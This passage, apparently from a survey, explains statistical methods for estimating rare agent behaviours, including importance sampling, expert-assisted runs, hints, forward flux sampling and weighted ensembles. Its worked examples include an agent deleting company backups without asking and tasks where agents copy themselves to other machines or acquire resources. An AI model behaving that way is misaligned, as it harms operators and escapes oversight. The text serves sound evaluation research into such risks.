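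Yang and colleagues tested this on 319 events with GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. The outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long. Most events required a particular word to appear somewhere in the output. The probabilities of these events can be estimated accurately for reference, because the model assigns the word a probability at each position of every ordinary output, even if the word never appears. The references for the rarest single-word events, with probabilities of a few in a billion, have relative errors of around 1%.

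The table shows some results for GPT-2 Small. The sample counts are the numbers of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference, and the last column also counts training. The final row gives averages over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples from the proposal | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a", "the" and "king" in any order, 10 tokens | 2 in 10,000 | 15,118 | 384 | 0.23 times |
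| "the", "was" and "connect" in any order, 10 tokens | 4 in a million | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was" and "connect" in that order, 10 tokens | 1 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| One chosen word, 50 tokens | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |

For single words with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the average saving in compute was more than 800-fold at every length and accuracy level plotted. These results are impressive, and the accurate references make them more convincing than most. But savings this large require a very rare event. At 2 in 10,000, the same probability as the reproduction task, the method used more than four times as much compute as plain sampling. Training alone uses 38,400 samples, which would take more than four years of agent time if each were an hour-long attempt by an agent.

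The allowed error is also large. With 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for the rarest single-word events were within a factor of about 15 of the reference. Events that required several words in any order were harder to estimate than those that required a fixed order, because the proposal had to cover every order. Agent tasks may be harder still, because they usually have many more ways to succeed.

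### Guiding unfinished texts

Another approach combines a proposal with something like splitting. Yang and colleagues report that in 2024 Stephen Zhao, Rob Brekelmans and colleagues proposed learning functions that score unfinished texts by how promising they are. The method generates many texts in parallel, regularly copying the promising ones and dropping the others, and uses weights to correct for this selection. For a rare event, the ideal score is again the committor, and learning it requires examples of the event, which are scarce.

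Yang and colleagues tried a variant that replaced the learned functions with a score from short look-aheads. On ten events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in a million, it was on average slightly less efficient than plain Monte Carlo, because the copies ended up descending from only a few beginnings, a problem that also affects splitting. This result is only weak evidence about how well the learned functions would do.

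### From short texts to agents

In an agent's trajectory, much of the text comes from tools and not from the model. Fortunately, the evaluator doesn't need to know how likely the tool results were. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the agent's tokens and of the tool results, each given everything before it. If the tools respond in the same way to the agent and to the proposal, their factors are equal in P(y) and Q(y) and cancel:

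w(y) = product of (agent's probability)/(proposal's probability) over the model's own tokens.

Angell and colleagues give a formula of this kind for conversations with several turns, but have not tested it. The cancellation can fail if the two models run at different speeds. Samples from Yang and colleagues' proposals took 10% to 14% longer to generate than samples from the original model, and under a one-hour limit the slower model would have less time left for the task. The evaluator could avoid this by limiting tokens and tool calls instead of time.

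A modified model also can't make the environment more favourable. If success requires a server that is available in only 1 of every 1,000 attempts, whatever the agent does, even the best proposal fails in the other 999.

Reasoning is part of the trajectory, so its tokens belong in the weight even if the grader never reads them. Suppose that an agent thinks of looking for the authors' model with probability 0.001, that the proposal does so with probability 0.5, and that both type the same command once they have the idea. The correct ratio for this step is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. An evaluator who compares only the probabilities of the command, given the reasoning, gets a ratio of 1 and overestimates the chance of this step by a factor of 500. If a company hides the reasoning, the evaluator cannot calculate the correct ratio from the visible text. Angell and colleagues include reasoning in their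 formula, but they tested only models that don't reason before answering.

Even when all the text is visible, the evaluator must be able to obtain the probability that the original model would generate the text the proposal generated. This was possible for only one of the five models in the SPROUT experiments. Steering and retraining require even more access because the evaluator has to change the model itself. Angell and colleagues suggest that future work could look for proposals that need only the model's output probabilities and the ability to supply the beginning of its answer.

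A hint in the prompt is one such proposal. The agent runs with the hint, and the evaluator calculates how likely the same tokens would have been without it. A human expert who selects among the agent's suggested actions also acts as a proposal, though the probabilities are harder to calculate.

The probabilities must be accurate and account for the agent's temperature and any cutoff on unlikely tokens. If the scoring software overstates the agent's log probability by 0.001 nats per token, the weight of a 5,000-token attempt will be about 150 times too high.

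Finally, training a proposal requires a signal that improves before the agent succeeds. Yang and colleagues could use the probability of the target word, but no single word means that an agent has reproduced a figure. For agents, they suggest using a necessary step as the surrogate. For example, an agent that destroys data must issue a delete command, so making that command more likely should also make the harmful event more likely. In a preliminary test with combinations of words, a surrogate for a broader event than the target was less accurate but still useful. On the reproduction task, a surrogate that rewards commands for training a model would not reward the second route, and successes by that route would have the largest weights.

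### Effective sample size

Evaluators commonly judge a set of weights by its effective sample size,

ESS = (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights).

The ESS is m when m successes have equal weights, and close to 1 when one weight is much larger than all the others combined. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes the well-known link between the ESS and the chi-square divergence. Yang and colleagues give the version for successes, in which the ESS divided by the number of successes approaches 1/(1 + χ²) for a large sample, with the same χ² as in the variance formula.

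A low ESS is a clear sign of a poor proposal, but a poor proposal can also produce a high ESS when the runs miss one of the routes to success. In the example with two routes, 74% of evaluations with 600 runs contain no success with the authors' model. A typical evaluation of this kind has 75 successes, each with a weight of 0.0008. Its ESS is 75, the highest possible value, and its estimate is 1 in 10,000, half the true probability. If one run with the same proposal also finds the authors' model, its weight of 0.2 is more than three times the total of the other 75. The ESS then falls to 1.7 and the estimate rises to about 4.3 in 10,000.

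This happens because the ESS depends only on the weights in the sample. A route that the proposal rarely takes is likely to be missing from the sample, and its low probability under the proposal also makes its weights large.

The estimated variance has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis drew samples from 100 tosses of a fair coin to estimate an average for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even when the actual error was large. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, but they also give a counterexample. Suppose a proposal chooses evenly among many outcomes, one of which has half of the target's probability, while the others share the rest equally. Until that one outcome appears, all the weights are equal and the largest share looks small, even though the estimate leaves out half of the target's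 probability.

Evaluators can also check that the weights of all runs, including failures, average about 1. An average far from 1 can reveal a mistake in scoring the tokens or a proposal that differs far too much from the agent. The check would not reveal the missing route in the example, because the agent takes that route in only 1 in 10,000 attempts, so omitting it lowers the average by only 0.0001.

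## Weighting runs in which an expert helped

Having an expert choose among an agent's suggested actions makes success more common, as modifying the model does, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals. Phuong and colleagues used this kind of help at milestones that the agent never passed by itself. Their method, expert best-of-N, discounts the estimated success probability according to how much the expert helped. The discount they use is wrong, but a correct one exists for some kinds of help.

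### Expert best-of-N

Højmark and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

1. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples N candidate messages from the model instead of one.
2. The evaluator sorts the candidates by the probability that the model gives to the whole message, with the most probable first.
3. An expert picks the first candidate on the list that they expect to make progress, and the agent continues from there.
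4. If the expert picked candidate i, the step costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.
5. The evaluator adds up the bits for the whole run. A total of B bits becomes a success probability of 2^(−B).

Each step therefore multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first candidate, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

The formula comes from information theory. If item i on a list has probability π, an efficient code needs −log₂ π bits to identify it. The factors 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1 over an infinite list, so they can serve as the probabilities for such a code. They also fall slowly, so picking the tenth candidate takes 6.8 bits, compared with 10 bits for a code based on 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

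But these probabilities describe a list in general and don't depend on how often this agent makes progress at this step. Suppose every message the agent could write would be useful. The expert takes the first, and the estimate falls by half when it should stay the same. After 20 such steps, the estimated success probability is about 1 in a million for a task that the agent always completes.

No formula can convert the number of bits of expert help alone into a success rate, as Højmark and colleagues show with an easy task and a hard one. If the evaluator adds trivial steps to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world", each step adds at least one bit but hardly changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, the two tasks have the same number of bits but still have very different success rates.

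The factor is more accurate on hard steps, where few candidates are useful. If exactly one of 16 candidates is useful and the order is random, the factor averages 1/17, close to the correct 1/16. If eight are useful, it averages 0.31 instead of 0.5. Sorting the candidates by probability changes these averages and can also make the factor too high. If the one useful candidate always comes first, the factor is 1/2, eight times too high, so the score is not a reliable lower bound either.

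### How the scores compared with real success rates

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on the ten tasks they had used to test milestones, with three runs per task and 16 candidates at each step. A run succeeded if it ended with the correct final answer. Because a probability of zero corresponds to an infinite number of bits, they left failed runs out of the average, which can only have raised the scores.

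Even so, the scores were far too low. In "double then double", the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on for eight steps. It completed the task in 96% of ordinary runs, but the score was 0.004, or 1/2⁸, which is the score for a run in which the expert takes the first candidate at all eight steps. The score for "freon volume" was 0.002, compared with a success rate of 0.58 when every milestone had to be correct and 0.91 when only the final answer counted. No task scored above 0.138, though the agent gave the right final answer more than 75% of the time on five tasks.

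The scores also put tasks in the wrong order. "Freon volume" scored lower than "agent script", which scored 0.008 and which the agent completed in only 3% of ordinary runs. Errors this large don't come from chance, even with only three runs per task.

### Deriving a correct weight

We can find the correct weight by looking at a single step. Let f(a) be the probability that the agent succeeds without further help after taking action a. The agent's chance of success before the step is the average of f(a) over the actions it might take.

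The evaluator samples N candidates a₁, …, a_N independently from the agent and picks candidate i with a known probability sᵢ, which may depend on the whole list. If the run later succeeds, it scores 1/(N sᵢ), and otherwise it scores 0. For a given list of candidates, the average score is

sum of sᵢ × f(aᵢ)/(N sᵢ) = (1/N) × sum of f(aᵢ),

where both sums cover the candidates that have some chance of selection. The sᵢ cancel. If every candidate has some chance, the result is the plain average of f over N independent samples from the agent, and on average this equals the agent's own chance of success. The same argument applies at every step, working backward from the last. A run in which the expert helps throughout therefore scores the product of its weights if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the average over many runs is an unbiased estimate of p.

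This weight only needs to be correct on average for each list the model produces. Statisticians call samples with such weights properly weighted. Ordinary importance sampling instead uses the ratio of two trajectory probabilities. Calculating that ratio here would require knowing how often the expert would end up with a given message, averaged over every list the model might have produced. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a way to steer a model's text by updating a weight after each token, and includes an extension to properly weighted proposals.

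The method works without token probabilities, as long as the evaluator can sample several independent messages from the model for the same context. The evaluator also doesn't need to copy the environment, because the agent carries out only the message that was picked.

In the simplest version, the expert marks the useful candidates and a random number generator picks one of them. If the expert marks m of the N, each has a selection probability of 1/m, so the weight is

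1/(N × 1/m) = m/N.

If four of the ten candidates are useful, the step has a weight of 0.4. If none is useful, the run ends with a score of 0, which the evaluator must include in the average.

Two details of expert best-of-N would break the derivation:

- It removes duplicates. If the agent writes the same correct command in nine of ten candidates and a wrong one in the tenth, the weight should be 0.9. Removing duplicates leaves one correct candidate out of two, and the weight becomes 0.5.
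- The expert always takes the first useful candidate. That candidate then has a selection probability of 1 and the others have 0, so the only valid weight is 1/N, whatever its rank. An estimate with this weight omits all the other useful candidates and is usually far too low.

### What the weight costs in variance and labour

Physicists have used almost the same weight since the 1950s. Prellberg (2012), in *From Rosenbluth Sampling to PERM*, explains its use for polymers, modelled as paths on a grid that never visit the same point twice. A path built by picking every direction at random soon runs into itself. The Rosenbluth method instead picks each step with equal probability from the m neighbouring points that are still free, and multiplies the path's weight by m. If no point is free, the path ends. Each point on a square grid has four neighbours, so dividing by 4 at each step gives a factor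 of m/4, the equivalent of m/N.

According to *Determination of the exponent gamma for SAWs on the two-dimensional Manhattan lattice*, the estimate of the total weight is unbiased, but the weights vary greatly for long paths. Prellberg describes the usual remedy, which is to split paths whose weight is above a target value and apply Russian roulette to those below it. For an agent, this would again require copying the environment.

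Suppose a task takes 20 steps, 65% of the agent's messages are useful at each step, and one useless message ruins the attempt. The success probability is 0.65²⁰, or about 1.8 in 10,000. If all useful messages are equally promising and each step has ten candidate messages, 25 runs with an expert give a relative error of about 27%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 74,000 attempts for the same precision. But the expert has to judge 5,000 candidates, which takes 83 hours at a minute each.

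### Rejected actions that could have worked

Under the weight m/N, rejected candidates have no chance of selection, so the estimate is unbiased only for the probability that the agent succeeds through actions the expert would approve. That probability is lower than p if rejected actions can also lead to success. On the reproduction task, an expert who thinks looking for the original authors' model is a distraction will always reject it. The estimate then averages 1 in 10,000, half the true value, as the milestone estimate does.

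The evaluator can correct this by occasionally picking from the whole list. Suppose the random number generator picks evenly among all ten candidates with probability 0.1, and otherwise among the four the expert approved. Each approved candidate then has a probability of 0.235 and a weight of 0.43, while each rejected one has a probability of 0.01 and a weight of 10. If the expert approves none, the generator picks evenly among all ten, and each has a weight of 1. With these weights, the estimate of p is unbiased.

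The weights increase the variance of the estimate. A successful run that includes two rejected actions has its weight multiplied by 100 from those two steps alone. If six of ten candidates are rejected at each of 20 steps, about 71% of runs will include at least one rejected action, and many of these will fail. Picking from the whole list less often wastes fewer runs but makes the weights of rejected actions even larger. If rejected actions rarely lead to success, a small set of runs will probably miss those successes, as with any rare route to success.

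### The Expert Completion Ratio

The researchers who tested expert best-of-N also proposed an alternative, the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the evaluator samples ten candidates, keeping any duplicates, and the expert counts how many would make progress. The step's success rate is that count divided by ten. The agent then continues from the candidate the expert thinks is best, and the evaluator combines the rates with the Bayesian formula used for milestones.

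The count is right, but continuing from the best candidate makes the estimate too high when useful candidates differ. Suppose the expert approves five of ten candidates. Four have a later success probability of 0.02 and one has 0.2, while the rejected five always fail. The agent's average chance of success over this list is

(4 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.2)/10 = 0.028.

The Expert Completion Ratio multiplies the share of useful candidates by the success probability of the best one. This gives 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10, which is 3.6 times too high.

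Picking at random among the five would give the correct estimate on average, because their mean success probability is 0.056 and half of that is 0.028. An evaluator can also favour the best candidate without adding bias, as long as the weight corrects for the preference. For instance, the expert could guess each candidate's later chance of success, and the generator could pick in proportion to these guesses. If the guesses are exact, it picks the best candidate with probability 0.2/0.28, or 0.71, and gives it a weight of 0.14. Each of the other four has a weight of 1.4. The weight times the later success probability is 0.028 for all five, so the choice adds no variance. Poor guesses would add variance but no bias, provided that every candidate that could succeed gets a guess above zero.

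The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes that all approved candidates are about equally promising and that rejected ones never succeed. They hoped that following the best candidate would, if anything, give an overestimate. In practice, the estimates were too low on eight of the ten tasks and too high on two:

| Task | Success rate, final answer only | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
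|---|---|---|---|
| agent script | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| debugging program | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.298 |
| marathon pace | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.082 |
| collatz sequence | 0.760 | 0.138 | 0.648 |
| secret santa | 0.480 | 0.017 | 0.364 |
| scavenger hunt | 0.790 | 0.004 | 0.367 |
| food sales | 0.950 | 0.055 | 0.696 |
| fibonacci square | 0.290 | 0.017 | 0.366 |
| freon volume | 0.910 | 0.002 | 0.239 |
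| double then double | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.984 |

The Expert Completion Ratio was closer to the success rate than expert best-of-N was on nine tasks, and the two were equally far off on "agent script". Each value is an average of only three runs, with unfinished runs counted as zero, so small differences mean little. But chance is unlikely to explain the errors on "freon volume" and "scavenger hunt", where the estimates were 67 and 42 percentage points too low.

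Part of this may be because the expert rejected messages that skipped a milestone but would still have led to the right answer. On "debugging program", "secret santa" and "food sales", the estimate was within four points of the rate at which the agent passed every milestone in order. Rejecting good messages lowers the estimate and following the best one raises it. These effects can offset each other, so a close match on one task is weak evidence that the method will be accurate on another.

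### Hints

An expert can also help by adding a hint to the prompt. The agent still writes every message itself, so the hinted agent is a proposal like any other, with the usual weight:

w(y) = (probability of y without the hint)/(probability of y with the hint).

When scoring the text without the hint, the evaluator has to remove the hint from the context at every turn. The probabilities with and without the hint both include the agent's reasoning.

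Researchers developed this correction for training. When a model fails all its attempts at a problem, it has no successes to learn from, so they give it a hint and then correct for it. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) uses such a weight so that hinted answers count toward performance without hints, and *Beacon* (2026) uses one for an agent that works with images and tools. The fullest analysis is by Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*. They prove that the corrected training signal is unbiased if the hinted model meets the support condition for importance sampling. They also prove that the weights of successful hinted answers to a problem average

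(success rate without the hint)/(success rate with the hint).

In one set of tests, showing the model a full reference solution raised its success rate on hard mathematics problems from 0.091 to 0.790. For a single problem with these two rates, the average weight of a successful run with help would be 0.091/0.790, or about 0.115. An evaluator can test the scoring software by checking that the average weight matches this ratio on an easier task, where both rates are easy to measure.

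The weights may still vary too much to be useful. Agrawal and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the variance of the correction for one token has a limit that depends on the length of the hint and not on the length of the answer. But the corrections for all the tokens in an attempt are multiplied together. If a hint has 20 tokens and each changes the log probability of the agent's next token by at most 0.001 nats, the correction for that token is at most about 2%. Over an attempt of 5,000 tokens, the product could in principle be as large as e¹⁰⁰. In training, Agrawal and colleagues correct each token separately and limit how much any correction can affect the update. An evaluator who did this would get a biased estimate.

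Hints work best when they make the agent more likely to do something it might have done anyway. In the reproduction task, suppose an agent that has installed the software visits the authors' website with probability 0.05, and a hint to look for published models raises this to 0.8. The visit then has a weight of 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06. Now suppose the hint gives the exact address of the trained model, which ends in 12 random characters. An agent that types this address gets a weight of almost zero, because it could not have guessed the characters. Without the hint, it might have found the same page by searching, but the hinted runs will almost never include that search, so in practice the estimate misses this route.

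### Text and repairs from the expert

When an expert writes a step for the agent, a single text replaces the agent's distribution, so the weight is the probability that the agent would have written exactly the same words. *ADHint* (2025), a training method that starts the model's answer with part of a teacher's solution, treats the copied tokens the same way by setting their sampling probability to 1.

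Such a weight is nearly useless for estimation. If the agent gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.3, the weight is less than 1 in 10⁵². If the agent would never produce the expert's text, the weight is zero and the run contributes nothing. The weight also omits every other way to write the same step, so the result is only a lower bound. As a last resort, Phuong and colleagues used a method of this kind, multiplying the probabilities that the model gave to each token of a human-written solution. Leaving the weight out gives the probability of success after the expert's step, which doesn't measure how often the agent would get that far alone.

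The same applies if the expert repairs a file, logs in to an account or restarts a server. These changes are not part of the agent's output, so their weight can't be calculated from the model's probabilities.

| Help from the expert | Weight | What the evaluator can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick from all the agent's candidates, with known probabilities | 1/(N sᵢ) at each step | The success probability p |
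| Random pick from the candidates the expert approves | m/N at each step | The probability of success through approved actions |
| First useful candidate, or the expert's favourite | 1/N at each step | A lower bound, usually far too low |
| Hint in the prompt | Probability without the hint/probability with it | p, if the weights don't vary too much |
| Text written by the expert | Probability that the agent writes the same text | A lower bound, usually close to zero |
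| Repair to a file, account or server | None | The success rate with this help |

### Expert bits as a measure of difficulty

The score from expert best-of-N can still help to compare models on the same tasks. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report on its open models of that name, uses it in this way for ten tasks in which an agent tries to copy itself to other machines or acquire resources. None of the three models completed any task without help:

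| Model | Milestones passed, out of 45 | Expert bits to complete all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 16 | 13,026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 12,462 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 | 11,046 |

Models that passed more milestones needed fewer bits, so the two measures rank the models in the same order. The bits also distinguish between models that never succeeded in ordinary runs. But Gemma's score, converted to a probability, would be about 1 in 10³⁷⁵¹, and much of that score could come from steps on which the expert took the first candidate.

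Because every step adds at least one bit to the score, a model that works in many short steps gets a worse score than one that does the same work in a few long ones. The score also depends on the expert, who may not notice that an unfamiliar approach would work. Evaluators should therefore use the same expert and number of candidates for all models, and report the number of steps alongside the bits.

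Højmark and colleagues note that the method works on tasks without clear milestones and can bring out behaviour that the agent rarely shows. A completed run shows that the agent could produce a useful message at every step within N samples. It is also an example of a successful trajectory, which can help the evaluator choose a progress measure or train a proposal.

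## Forward flux sampling, weighted ensemble and transition path sampling

Many molecules spend a long time in one form and then change quickly to another. A protein might stay folded for a millisecond and then unfold within a microsecond. A simulation that advances two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step would need about 500 billion steps to cover the wait and only 500 million to cover the change. Chemists want to know how often and by what path such changes happen without simulating all the waiting.

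An agent that fails thousands of times before it succeeds presents a similar problem. Three of the chemists' methods sample only from the agent and need no token probabilities, so they avoid the main obstacle to importance sampling. But the evaluator must be able to restart the agent partway through an attempt.

### Forward flux sampling

Allen, Warren and ten Wolde introduced forward flux sampling in 2005 to study genetic switches, in which a cell flips between two stable patterns of gene activity. The method estimates the rate of these flips, or the average number per unit of time. It uses a progress measure and a series of levels, which chemists call an order parameter and interfaces.

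1. Run a long simulation of the molecule in its initial form. Each time it leaves this form and crosses the first level, save its state. The number of crossings divided by the simulated time is the flux.
2. Start new simulations from randomly chosen saved states. Each one ends when the molecule reaches the second level or returns to its initial form. Record the fraction that reach the second level, and save their states.
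3. Repeat step 2 for each further level, until the last one, which is the final form.
4. Multiply the flux by all the fractions.

For example, suppose the molecule crosses the first level 1,000 times in a microsecond, a flux of one billion per second. If the later fractions are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the rate is 100,000 changes per second, or one every 10 microseconds on average.

Apart from the flux, forward flux sampling is fixed-effort splitting. An ordinary attempt at a task has a definite start, so the evaluator can multiply the fractions to get the success probability without needing a flux. The flux becomes useful for an agent that works continuously. Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers, and the evaluator wants to know how often it deletes the backups. It opens the backup folder 20 times a week, writes a delete command 1% of those times, and runs the command without asking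 in 0.5% of the cases where it writes one. The rate is 20 × 0.01 × 0.005, or 0.001 per week. One agent would delete the backups about once in 19 years, but 10,000 such agents would do it ten times a week in total. This calculation assumes that the agent's situation stays roughly the same from week to week.

A milestone estimate is very similar to forward flux sampling if its later stages start from the agent's own saved states, and it then has the same weaknesses, which chemists have documented. Højmark and colleagues used the agent's own saved states where they could.

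One weakness of forward flux sampling is its sensitivity to the progress measure, also called the order parameter. Juraszek and Bolhuis (2008), in *Rate Constant and Reaction Coordinate of Trp-Cage Folding in Explicit Water*, calculated how fast a small protein folds and unfolds using both forward flux sampling and transition interface sampling, a related method that also regenerates the early parts of each path. The two results differed by four orders of magnitude. They thought this was probably because forward flux sampling depends more on the order parameter. It never changes the part of a path before a saved state, so if the states saved at the first level are mostly of the wrong kind, later stages can't correct this.

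Another weakness is that the original method assumes a system crosses the levels one at a time, but a growing crystal can absorb a cluster of molecules at once and skip a level. In *Forward-Flux Sampling with Jumpy Order Parameters*, Haji-Akbari (2018) found that the conventional method can then underestimate the rate by several orders of magnitude, and proposed a version that allows jumps. An agent makes the same kind of jump if it finds the original authors' trained model and goes straight from M1 to success.

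Saving too few independent starting states is also a problem, and the number of saved states can overstate how many are independent. A molecule near the first level may cross it ten times in quick succession, producing ten nearly identical states. If 100 saved states come from ten such bursts, they are about as useful as ten independent states. If 10% of states are promising, ten independent states have a 35% chance of including no promising ones, while 100 almost always include at least one. Agent attempts that start separately don't produce bursts, but few of them may reach the first level, as on the "agent script" task.

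A variant called stochastic-process rare event sampling branches at fixed times instead of at levels. The weighted ensemble method also branches at fixed times, and it doesn't need ordered levels.

### Weighted ensemble

Huber and Kim introduced the weighted ensemble method in 1996 to simulate how proteins meet and bind. It follows a fixed number of trajectories, called walkers, whose weights always add up to 1.

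1. Start N walkers from the beginning, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let every walker continue for a fixed time or a fixed number of turns.
3. Sort the walkers into bins, so that those in the same bin have similar prospects.
4. Decide how many walkers each occupied bin should have next. Every occupied bin must get at least one, and the total must be N.
5. In each bin, draw that many walkers at random, allowing repeats, with chances proportional to their weights. Give every copy an equal share of the bin's total weight.
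6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the end of the attempt, but don't copy after the last period. Add up the weights of the walkers that succeeded.

Weighted ensemble usually copies walkers in bins that have few and removes some from crowded bins, but the total weight in each bin stays the same.

Consider the version of the reproduction task where 5% of agents that install the software visit the original authors' website, and 2% of those find a trained model there. Suppose each stage takes 20 minutes and the evaluator sorts 200 walkers every 20 minutes.

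- After 20 minutes, about 20 walkers have installed the software, with a total weight of 0.1. The other 180 have failed. One walker can represent all of these, with a weight of 0.9, and it needs no further computation. The remaining 199 walkers become copies of the 20 installations, each with a weight of about 0.0005.
- After 40 minutes, about 10 walkers have trained the model and another 10 have reached the website. Each group has a total weight of about 0.005. The evaluator puts them in separate bins and makes 99 copies in each, with a weight of about 0.00005 per copy.
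- After an hour, about two walkers in each group succeed. The four successes have a total weight of about 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000, which is the true success probability.

The evaluator did not have to decide whether visiting the website is more or less progress than training a model. Splitting would have required this decision because its levels follow a single scale.

The proof that the estimate is unbiased is the same as for splitting, except for the copying step. Suppose a walker has weight w, its bin has total weight W, and the bin will have n walkers next. Each draw picks this walker with probability w/W and gives the copy a weight of W/n. The expected total weight of its copies is therefore

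n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w.

The bin's weight and the number of copies cancel, so a poor choice of bins cannot bias the estimate. The evaluator can change the bins during the run, as long as the choice depends only on what has happened so far. As in splitting, each copy needs the full state.

### A weighted ensemble of unfinished texts

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to text generation, with each unfinished text as a walker. All walkers stop at regular checkpoints, where the software sorts and copies them, and the original model then continues every copy. The event occurs if a separate model scores the finished text above some threshold, for example for toxicity.

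For a finite number of walkers, the variance of the estimate is a sum of two kinds of terms, averaged over repetitions of the procedure:

- For each period between checkpoints, add up wᵢ² × Uᵢ over all walkers. Here wᵢ is the weight of walker i, and Uᵢ is the variance of the committor it will have at the end of the period.
- For each time the walkers are copied, add up W_b² × V_b/n_b over all bins. Here W_b is the total weight of bin b, V_b is the variance of the committor among the walkers in it (counting each by its weight), and n_b is the number of copies made.

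The second kind of term is zero if all walkers in a bin have the same chance of success. Bins therefore only need to group walkers with similar chances, even if those chances are unknown.

The formula also implies that, for large N, the variance is lowest when each bin's share of the walkers is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its walkers' committor values at the next checkpoint. Suppose one bin has a weight of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.0001, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The products are 0.00009 and 0.001, so the lighter bin should get about 92% of the walkers. Liu and colleagues use a simpler rule that gives every occupied bin about the same number. Very fine bins can then be wasteful, because unpromising bins get about as many walkers as promising ones.

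They also prove that with many walkers the errors become normally distributed if the evaluator fixes the bins beforehand. Their own bins depend on the data, so they treat the variance formula as an approximation, but the estimate is still unbiased.

Early scores hardly distinguish unfinished texts, because the opening of a story that will turn toxic may be as harmless as any other. Liu and colleagues therefore start by sorting texts by the model's internal activations, using the k-means algorithm to group texts whose activations are close together. At a checkpoint chosen in advance, the software switches to sorting by score. This method requires no training.

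The first test measured how often TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, continues a story in a toxic way. For one prompt, about a girl who finds a strange cabinet, about a million plain samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000. The researchers then made 40 estimates with the weighted ensemble, each with a budget of 14,336 samples. The gain in the table is the variance of plain sampling divided by the variance of the method, for the same number of samples. The first row and the relative errors are calculated from the published figures.

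| How the texts are sorted | Relative error of one estimate | Estimates of zero | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, no sorting | 237% | 84% | 1 |
| At random | 565% | 91% | 0.18 |
| By toxicity score only | 386% | 6% | 0.38 |
| By layer 3 activations for the latest token, then by score | 236% | 9% | 1.01 |
| By activations from layer 3 and the final layer for the latest token, then by score | 167% | 6% | 2.02 |
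| By layer 4 activations averaged over all tokens, then by score | 161% | 3% | 2.16 |

The choice of bins matters. Random bins and score-only bins did worse than plain sampling, even though all the estimates are unbiased. To match the best result, which used 14,336 weighted ensemble samples, plain sampling would need about 31,000. This gain is modest, and it may be slightly overstated because the table shows selected configurations from a larger set.

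By the same calculation, two methods that learn a proposal did worse than plain sampling on this prompt: the steering method of Angell and colleagues, and a method using the learned scoring functions of Stephen Zhao and colleagues. Their gains were about 0.5 and 0.6.

Liu and colleagues also emphasise that the average estimates are close to the reference, with the best configuration's average only 4% away. This is weak evidence, because the relative error is about 28% for the reference, which comes from just 13 toxic stories, and about 25% for the average of 40 estimates. The average for score-only bins was 50% above the reference, but that could also be due to chance.

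The effective sample size was even more misleading here than in the earlier example with two routes. The best configuration had an effective sample size of 752, which would suggest a relative error of about 4% if the toxic stories were independent. The actual relative error, revealed only by repeating the whole procedure, was 161%, because many of the stories were copies with the same beginning.

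A second test measured harmful answers from two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the paper's main table, Llama gave harmful answers to prompts from three categories 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25% of the time. The weighted ensemble with activations gave average estimates of 2.2%, 3.2% and 0.31% over five repetitions, closer to these rates than either method with a learned proposal. But these events are common enough for plain sampling. With the stated budget of 1,024 samples, plain sampling would give estimates with standard deviations of about 0.50, 0.60 and 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.52, 0.76 and 0.07 for the weighted ensemble. The weighted ensemble showed no advantage on the first two prompts. It looks better on the third, though five repetitions are too few to measure a standard deviation well.

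The weighted ensemble has a more distinctive advantage in the third test, where Liu and colleagues generated toxic stories for one threshold, then lowered it and scored the same stories again. At the lowest threshold, the two methods with learned proposals gave estimates about 60% too low because their proposals had concentrated on the original event. The weighted ensemble with activations stayed within about 2% of the reference. Its samples come from the original model, so their weights remain valid for any event the evaluator defines later.

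### What changes for an agent with tools

Copying an unfinished text takes almost no resources, but for an agent, the evaluator must also copy the environment. Using 200 walkers may require saving up to 200 machines at once, which would take 1.6 terabytes if each has 8 GB of memory. Saving only the disks, as SPROUT does, takes much less space.

The walkers also have to wait for each other at every checkpoint. If checkpoints come at fixed times, some agents will be in the middle of a turn, and the evaluator should let them finish it before saving. If checkpoints come after a fixed number of turns, one long training job can hold up the rest of the walkers. The toxic stories had more than 20 checkpoints, but an agent run should probably use far fewer, because small errors in restoring states compound.

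Activations don't reflect anything in the environment that the agent hasn't seen, so an evaluator could combine them with direct checks, such as whether a trained model exists. Liu and colleagues suggest sorting by the score alone, or using a separate model to turn each text into a vector, if a company doesn't provide activations. They haven't tested the second option, and either one could increase the variance.

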